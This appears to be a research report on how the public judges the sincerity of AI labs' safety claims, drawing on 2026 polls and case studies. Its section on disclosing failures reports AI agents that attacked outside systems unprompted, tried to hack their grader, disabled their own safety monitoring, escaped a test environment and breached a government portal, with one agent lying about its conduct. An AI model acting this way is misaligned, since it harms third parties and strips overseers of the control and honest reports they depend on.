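CNBC and the research company Generation Lab polled more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 in August. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the poll named nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" TechSpot gives the percentages of respondents who trusted them.

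| Measure | Who answered | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation rank, reported by Axios | Adults familiar with the company | 15th | 68th |
| More trusted of the two assistants, Zou | AI users who ranked both | 59% | 41% |
| Among the three most trusted assistants, Zou | AI users who knew the assistant but did not use it | 41% | 54% |
| Trust in the chief executive, reported by TechSpot | Adults aged 18 to 34 | 24% | 31% |

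Anthropic did better among people who knew the company or used its product, and worse among everyone else.

### Reputation among people who know the company

To choose companies for the Harris ranking, pollsters asked 6,226 people in December 2025 which companies had the best and worst reputations. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, another 18,523 people rated companies from the resulting list of 100. Each company's score comes from 325 people who said they were very or somewhat familiar with it. (Axios says each person rated three companies on seven dimensions, while The Harris Poll says two companies on six. The total of 32,500 ratings fits the second account better.)

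In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) report that 96% of the 2,187 registered voters they surveyed in March had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school, 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and about 12 points higher among men than women.

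A company can score well just because its raters are unusual. Suppose 30% of adults follow technology news and would give any AI lab 80 out of 100, while the other 70% would give any lab 65. A lab that everyone knows would score 69.5, and a lab known only to those who follow the news would score 80, although nobody rates one lab above the other. That 10.5-point gap is large for this ranking. In 2024, when OpenAI also came 68th, its score of 71.8 was only 9.4 points behind first-place Nvidia, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024).

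The Harris Poll weights each company's raters to match the adult population on key demographics. This should correct for having too many graduates or men among the raters, but not for raters being more interested in technology than the public is. *Few People Trust AI*, by the reputation consultancy Caliber, contrasts Meta, which is widely known but scores poorly for trust, with Anthropic, Cohere, Perplexity and Mistral AI, which are little known but score well. Only Anthropic among those four meets this report's definition of a mission-founded lab, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on a mission.

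New entrants do not always rank high, however. OpenAI came 68th when it entered in 2024, and Axios concluded at the time that Americans seemed to trust Nvidia and Microsoft on AI more than OpenAI. The first mission-founded lab in the ranking therefore got no visible advantage over an established software company, though it scored 12 points higher than Meta.

Politics might also help explain Anthropic's rank. Republicans and Democrats gave it scores within 1 point of each other, while Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did. Axios (2026) reported that Americans' favourite brands that year were ones they saw as politically neutral. But OpenAI also ranked 68th in 2024, when its partisan gap was only 1 point, which counts against this explanation.

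Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms early in 2026 may also have affected the scores. Any such effect would be a response to the company's conduct. One woman in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* said the refusal had made her more positive about Anthropic than about any other AI company. She did not mention the founders' reasons for starting it.

The ranking is a poor measure of sincerity. In 2026, the Harris Poll removed its questions on values and good causes and kept those on trust, character and business trajectory. A fast-growing company could therefore earn a high score from people who had never considered its motives.

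### Trust among users and non-users

Zou's comparison of pairs of assistants comes closer to the pattern we would expect if a founding mission earned a lab extra credit. People who ranked both assistants in a pair placed Claude above ChatGPT by 59 to 41 and above Google's Gemini by 66 to 34. They placed ChatGPT above Gemini by 60 to 40 and above Microsoft's Copilot by 61 to 39. Both mission-founded labs' products thus ranked above an assistant from an older technology company.

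But most of these people had used the assistants. Zou describes them in one place as people who ranked both products and in another as people who had used both. Among people who knew an assistant but didn't use it, the order was reversed. Of these, 60% put Gemini among their three most trusted assistants, 54% put ChatGPT there and 41% put Claude there. If a mission earned trust from people who had never used the product, Claude and ChatGPT should have beaten Gemini in this group too.

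The figures for non-users are less damaging to Claude than they look, because each person could choose only a top three. On average, people knew about six of the eight assistants in the survey. Someone who used ChatGPT and Gemini would probably put both in the top three, leaving one place for the other four assistants and giving Claude a 25% chance of getting it. Someone who used Gemini but not ChatGPT might have two places left for five assistants, giving ChatGPT a 40% chance. On these rough assumptions, Claude did 16 points better than chance and ChatGPT 14 points better, so the two were about level.

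The groups of non-users also differed in size. About 45% of the sample knew of Claude but didn't use it, compared with only 13% for ChatGPT. People who use AI assistants but avoid the most popular one may have unusual opinions about it.

Claude's users were no more likely to trust it than ChatGPT's users were to trust ChatGPT. Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users, and ChatGPT's figures imply that about 78% of its users put it in theirs. Zou emphasises that Claude's figure was 35 points higher among users than non-users, compared with a 24-point gap for ChatGPT, but Claude's gap was larger because fewer non-users trusted it.

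Zou concludes that people come to trust newer assistants by using them, but acknowledges that people may instead choose an assistant because they already trust it. The share of users who trust an assistant can also rise because people who don't trust it are more likely to stop using it. For example, if 100 people try Claude, half of them may trust it from the start. If 12 of those who trust it and 38 of the others then stop using it, 76% of the remaining users trust it, although nobody has changed their mind.

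Other surveys have found that people who use AI more are generally more positive about it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. But this can't explain why people preferred Claude to ChatGPT, because Zou found that trust in AI in general was almost the same among users of each major assistant, at 35% to 37%.

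A more plausible explanation is that Claude suits the people who choose it. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, although only 7% of users relied on it for most of their work. Those users gave it the highest marks for suiting their needs. Most people start with ChatGPT, so someone who uses both has probably sought out Claude.

Zou's sample also had a much higher share of Claude users than the general public, at 34%. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted the same month with 1,690 American adults, about 13% of those who had used any AI tool in the past 30 days had used Claude.

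Much of Zou's survey was about privacy, and Zou presents trust mainly as a question of which company will handle sensitive information responsibly. A person could trust Anthropic with their conversations and still doubt its judgment about when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Young adults and chief executives

In the CNBC poll, a majority of respondents distrusted each executive named. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him, followed by Altman at 31%, Elon Musk at 30% and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at 29%. Google's Sundar Pichai got 26% and Amodei 24%. Only the two leaders of Palantir, a data analytics company, did worse than Amodei.

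Press reports differ on some of these numbers. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust of Altman at about 75%, but Wilkins gives 69%, which matches TechSpot's figure of 31% for trust. Gizmodo seems to have rounded some percentages heavily.

Whichever report is right, the heads of the two mission-founded labs averaged 27.5%, compared with 30% for the heads of Microsoft, Google and Meta. The poll therefore provides no evidence that labs get extra credit for a founding mission.

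But it may be unfair to less famous executives. Wherever press reports give both figures, trust and distrust add up to 100%, which leaves no share for people who had never heard of the person. In January 2026, the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) published a Morning Consult poll that let people say they had no opinion. In that poll, 44% had no opinion of Altman and 30% viewed him unfavourably, while only 18% had no opinion of the better-known Zuckerberg.

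If people who don't recognise a name answer "don't trust", a low score can reflect unfamiliarity as well as distrust. Amodei could score 24% because everyone knows him and about a quarter trust him, or because 40% know him and 60% of those trust him. Fewer people have heard of Anthropic than of OpenAI, so unfamiliarity probably lowered Amodei's score more than Altman's.

Name recognition can't explain the whole ranking, because Nadella is less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg and still scored higher than both. People may have judged him by Microsoft, a familiar company with relatively few recent controversies. They may have similarly judged Pichai by Google, and he scored only 2 points higher than Amodei.

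The poll's age limit also matters. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of people aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share among all adults fell from 31% to 27%. So a poll of young people will tend to find less trust in every AI executive than a poll of all adults would.

### An industry that few people trust

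In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic paid for the survey and cites it alongside its proposals for mandatory safety testing, and low trust in AI companies would strengthen the case for those proposals. But other pollsters have found similar results.

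In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. The wording was different, so the higher figure does not mean that trust had risen since Anthropic's survey. In Britain, Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies. Tobacco and gambling companies were still far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

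Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found AI to be the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories, even after adjusting for awareness to account for distrust that might come from people who barely know the companies. Of the AI brands it tracked, 60% were among the most distrusted quarter of all brands.

The newest polls are of limited help in comparing labs. Quinnipiac asked about AI leaders as a group, as did YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) in November. If the public trusts a mission-founded lab more than its rivals, a question about the whole industry would not show it.

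It could also earn credit and still be distrusted. In the earlier example, an early initiative raised an observer's confidence in a firm's sincerity from 0.30 to 0.56. On the same evidence, an observer who started at 0.15 would reach only 0.35. That is more than double the starting estimate, but this person would still tell a pollster that the company was probably insincere.

### How people explain the labs' motives

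Verasight's survey included a rare question about motive. It said that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked why.

| View of the companies' proposals | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Mainly meant to protect the public | 9% |
| Mainly meant to benefit the companies | 43% |
| Equally motivated by both | 15% |
| Not sure | 33% |

Among people under 30, 53% thought the companies' proposals for regulation mainly served the companies themselves. This is an example of discounting, since keeping out competitors would be a sufficient reason to ask for regulation. The question didn't distinguish mission-founded labs from other companies, so the result can't show whether people judge Anthropic's proposals more favorably than Meta's.

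Two other questions in the survey allow a rough comparison. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government over the safety of a model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. The survey also asked who should have the final say in such disputes generally, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies and 35% were unsure.

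Among all respondents, Anthropic by name did no better than AI companies as a group. Among those who picked a side, it did somewhat better, at 32% compared with 23%. The difference could reflect a small amount of extra credit. But people who followed the dispute may have been more interested in AI and more sympathetic to the companies, or they may have thought the government was wrong about this particular model.

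Either way, most people who stated a preference wanted an outside judge. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, similarly found that 62% supported government-led safety standards and 24% supported standards set and checked by the companies themselves.

### An experiment on the founding story

None of these surveys varied what people knew about a lab's founding, so none can show that a mission causes trust. Verasight used a suitable method in its survey, but for a different subject. It described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, telling about half the respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the rest only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it.

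The same method could test whether a founding mission affects how people judge a lab's motives. All participants would read that a lab had delayed a model, citing safety. One group would also read that the founders had started the lab to make AI safe, and another that the company had adopted a safety programme years later. Researchers would then ask why the lab had delayed the model, with separate questions about concern for safety, publicity and commercial advantage. With about 850 people in each group, as in Verasight's experiment, a difference of six percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

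The study would have to use an invented lab, like the invented food company in Groza and colleagues' experiments. A second version that named Anthropic or OpenAI would show how much of any effect remains when people already know something about the lab.

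## How audiences read AI labs' safety decisions

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence is public comment on real decisions. In 2026 several labs made well-publicised safety decisions, and officials, customers, journalists, rivals and former employees said publicly why they thought the labs had made them.

Many of these people stood to gain if others believed them. The decisions were not randomly assigned to labs, so any two cases differ in many ways besides the founders' motives. Some critics thought a lab's policy was wrong but didn't doubt that its leaders were sincere, so hostility is an unreliable sign that a critic doubted a lab's sincerity.

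### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the language.

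Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he explained that he thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Reading the refusal as pacifism would be a mistake, because he did not reject such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence.

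Tom's Hardware reported that the contract at stake was worth $200 million. Hegseth also declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Amodei said the government had never before given an American company that label. In August, a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

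The research on motives suggests that Anthropic's refusal should earn credit, because the company had set a specific limit in advance and kept to it even when doing so harmed the company. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute reasoned similarly, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was admirable for a company to stand by its ethics and business choices when the government's response might cripple it.

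Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon called Amodei a liar with a God complex. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little, and the dispute was mainly about who should set them. Anthropic replied that the legal wording in the department's proposed compromise would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it liked.

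Some of Anthropic's opponents seem to have thought the company was entirely sincere. President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", attributing its conduct to conviction. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the contract allowed. That fear makes sense only if Anthropic's leaders might act on their principles.

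People usually approve of values-driven motives in experiments, but the experiments mostly used causes with few opponents, such as helping homeless people or cleaning up pollution. When people reject a company's values, believing that the company is sincere can make them like it less, as happened to AT&T over Planned Parenthood.

Customers reacted in the opposite way from the Pentagon. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded phone app in the United States. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, its downloads fell 13%, and one-star reviews rose 775%.

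Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's contract similar to those Anthropic had asked for. Both labs were founded on a safety mission, yet many customers rewarded Anthropic and punished OpenAI. Timing can explain the difference better than a mission they shared. Anthropic had just lost a contract over its limits, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours. Winning the contract was reason enough for OpenAI to sign, so customers had little cause to look for a more principled motive.

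The download figures still overstate how much the refusal achieved. 9to5Mac reports that Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl adverts that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Percentage rises also don't show how many people took part, and downloading a free app takes no sacrifice. The new customers made up for some of what Anthropic lost, but this weakens the evidence of sincerity only if Amodei expected to gain them.

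More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, according to *Unprecedented AI Industry Alliance Backs Anthropic in Legal Fight Against the Pentagon* (2026). Their employers competed with Anthropic for Pentagon contracts, so the employees' support is harder to dismiss as self-interest, although they may have wanted their own companies to be free to refuse the Pentagon.

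If Google had refused the same terms at a comparable sacrifice, its refusal would have been about equally good evidence of conviction, and might even have been more surprising. But Anthropic's founding story gave journalists a standard to judge it by, whether or not it also gave them a reason to trust it. Scientific American asked whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could keep to its ethical limits inside classified military networks, a question that would make little sense about Google.

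### Withdrawing a promise to pause

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version withdrew a commitment in the same week that Anthropic defended another at great expense.

The first version, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The new version has no such commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that some demanding measures, including a high standard of protection against model theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

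When Anthropic (2026) announced the change to its scaling policy, it said it had learned from two years of using the policy and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review. Semafor repeats an executive's blunter explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a careful lab that pauses alone falls behind, and less careful labs build the most powerful models.

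Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. Mowshowitz also asked why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

Their reaction fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that breaking a concrete promise looks more hypocritical than breaking a vague one. They were also the people most likely to have valued the promise. Gioino lists the scaling policy among the things that won over Anthropic's specialist admirers. Most of the public had probably never heard of the policy, so they would not have felt let down.

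The critics' broader complaint about worthless promises follows from the earlier example, in which a careless company lost 0.5 points on average by making a promise. Suppose the company can openly withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and that it then loses only 0.5 points instead of the 2 it would lose if exposed. It now gains 0.25 points on average by promising, so careless companies will promise too, and the public can no longer use a promise to tell them from careful ones.

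Anthropic's defenders can reply that it announced the change instead of ignoring the rule in secret. Jordan and colleagues found that people judge others less harshly when they admit they fall short, so an open withdrawal should look less hypocritical than a secret breach. But announcing the change does not give back the trust, staff and investment that the earlier wording may have attracted.

The revision is weak evidence about motive, because a lab that feared a reckless competitor and a lab that wanted to protect its sales would both have reason to drop the pause. It does show that observers should have given the 2023 promise less weight than its wording seemed to justify.

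Semafor also reports that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar doubts about whether one company could slow down without regulation. He was commenting on competition, but Anthropic used the same argument to explain why it had removed a published promise, which invited a charge of hypocrisy.

OpenAI took a decade to move its business from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation. Its leaders argued that building advanced AI required far more money than donors would give, and that the non-profit would stay in control. Investors' returns now matter to the company, although its founders had said they would not.

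The best-known critic is Elon Musk, a co-founder who sued OpenAI. In January 2026, according to Sustainable Tech Partner, a federal judge refused to dismiss Musk's claims and said a jury could decide whether OpenAI had misled him as it moved away from non-profit status. Much of the case depends on what the founders intended when they made their promises, which makes their motives a legal question. The ruling does not mean the judge believed Musk's claims, and Musk runs a competing AI developer.

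Meta and Google never offered to forgo profits, so earning them doesn't contradict what either company said about its purpose. If Newman and Cain's experimental findings on tainted altruism apply here, OpenAI may get less credit than either company for building a profitable business, even if it gives away more of the proceeds.

### Asking everyone to slow down

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), insiders increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed, but no lab could risk slowing down alone.

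Six weeks later, Amodei called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also asked labs in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

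At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that these included independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

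VandeHei and Allen found the requests believable because businesses have usually fought limits on competition, and these businesses were asking for them. Their reasoning applies Harold Kelley's augmentation principle to an industry. Berkowitz pointed to a more strategic motive. With congressional elections 51 days away and voters alarmed, publicly putting safety first might be the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

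David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that, unlike a large lab with one family of models, a small company with many custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

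Sacks's argument about costs could be right even if Amodei is completely sincere. In a March podcast described by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group, Sacks himself criticised Anthropic's "regulatory capture strategy" but acknowledged that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, adding, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down would be evidence of sincerity, because doing so alone is expensive and an insincere lab would rarely do it. But a sincere lab might also refuse, for fear of handing the lead to someone worse.

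Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is sincere. The observer also thinks a sincere lab would slow down alone with 20% probability, and an insincere one with 2% probability. If the lab slows down alone, the observer's confidence that it is sincere should rise to 81%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to 26%. Under these assumptions, passing Sacks's test would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than failing it would be of insincerity.

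Anthropic's six-week delay is limited evidence that its concern for safety is sincere, because outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up or whether the next model would have been late anyway. The delay shows that a lab can still hold back its work without a formal commitment to pause, which makes the February revision look somewhat less damaging than critics feared.

President Trump was as suspicious as Sacks but assumed that regulation would hurt the labs. He spoke of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the cost, the labs' request for regulation is good evidence that they are sincere, because a company that cared only about money would not make it. The cynical explanation works only if big labs would benefit from regulation, as Sacks assumed.

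Dave Karpf has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but not that Altman or Musk do. He still opposes Amodei's proposals, arguing that all of them benefit Anthropic and that evaluators with desks at a lab would come to depend on it. He thinks nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, since readers who consider Amodei the good AI executive find it responsible and those who consider him a huckster find more salesmanship.

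Karpf reads similar statements more kindly when they come from Amodei, which is the nearest thing in the episode to benefit of the doubt. But a founding mission doesn't explain this, because OpenAI had one too. Karpf's evidence that Amodei puts business first is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman had just delayed OpenAI's, citing safety. A reader who judged the two men only by their listing decisions would have rated Altman above Amodei, although Altman may have had commercial reasons to wait.

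Amodei openly says that responsible practices help Anthropic compete. In the November essay he writes that many recruits joined because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He hopes rivals will then copy the practice. He offers this as proof that good conduct spreads, and it may be. It also means that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it hire, so a lab that cared only about hiring would have reason to adopt some of the same practices.

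On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the executives' exchange of public support six days earlier amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that slowing down would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also accept that labs may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

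Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, spoke of "private self-serving agreements", but their main complaint is about how an agreement would affect customers. Rowley even agrees with the labs that AI could escape human control. Amodei had raised the legal problem in his essay and asked for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said the work didn't need to wait for one.

The plaintiffs made the same allegation against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Google was not founded with a safety mission. Hassabis's endorsement drew no harsher a response than Amodei's essay. But Sacks directed his dare at the two labs that were founded with a safety mission. That may be because Amodei had started the discussion, or because people demand more proof from companies that claim to put safety first.

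The employees who signed the July letter met similar suspicion. The AI Daily Brief found that the most common objection was that they could stop doing the work themselves. Steven Sinofsky wrote, "Please government, stop the very work I am doing." Others accused the signatories of showing off their virtue. Google and Meta employees had signed too, so people clearly suspect moral posturing even when a company wasn't founded on safety.

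### Disclosing failures and leaving in protest

Amodei was alarmed partly by an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's support for a slowdown was therefore reactive, and Anthropic's new commitment to outside evaluators was at least partly reactive.

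By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

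A company that publishes such details gives its critics material without any obvious gain in sales. The details also matter because, as Jordan and colleagues found, a confession has to correct a particular false impression. An account of an agent lying about its own conduct might do that, while a general remark that AI is risky would not.

Credit for disclosure also depends on whether the facts would have come out anyway and on how soon the company tells those affected. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Publishing many cases in October does not address the complaint about the three-month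 delay in telling the government.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time in late September after agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, so both deserve some credit. But OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of conviction because it followed the company's own failure, which observers could see as enough to explain it.

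Some of the labs' own staff were unconvinced. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

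By the augmentation principle, a critic who gives up a well-paid job to speak out seems more sincere than the company does in its reply, though the criticism may still be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same lab and both took the risk of extinction seriously, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Former employees may also have grievances, and current employees have jobs and shares to protect.

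In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, urged employees who care about safety to leave. Someone could agree with him without thinking that Altman or Amodei is lying, if they believe that competition will override good intentions or that safety researchers can do more good elsewhere.

Resignations like these would probably attract less attention at Meta or Google, and might be rarer there even if those companies behaved no better. Suppose two labs have 1,000 employees each, and 400 people joined the mission-founded lab because of safety, while 50 joined the other for that reason. If the labs behave identically and 1% of these safety-motivated employees resign in protest each year, the mission-founded lab will average four such resignations a year, and the other lab will average one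 every two years. A journalist who counted resignations would conclude that the mission-founded lab was eight times worse.

If many people took Bengio's advice, the same arithmetic would be misleading in the other direction. The labs would lose the employees most likely to object, so a later year without protests would be little evidence that their conduct had improved.
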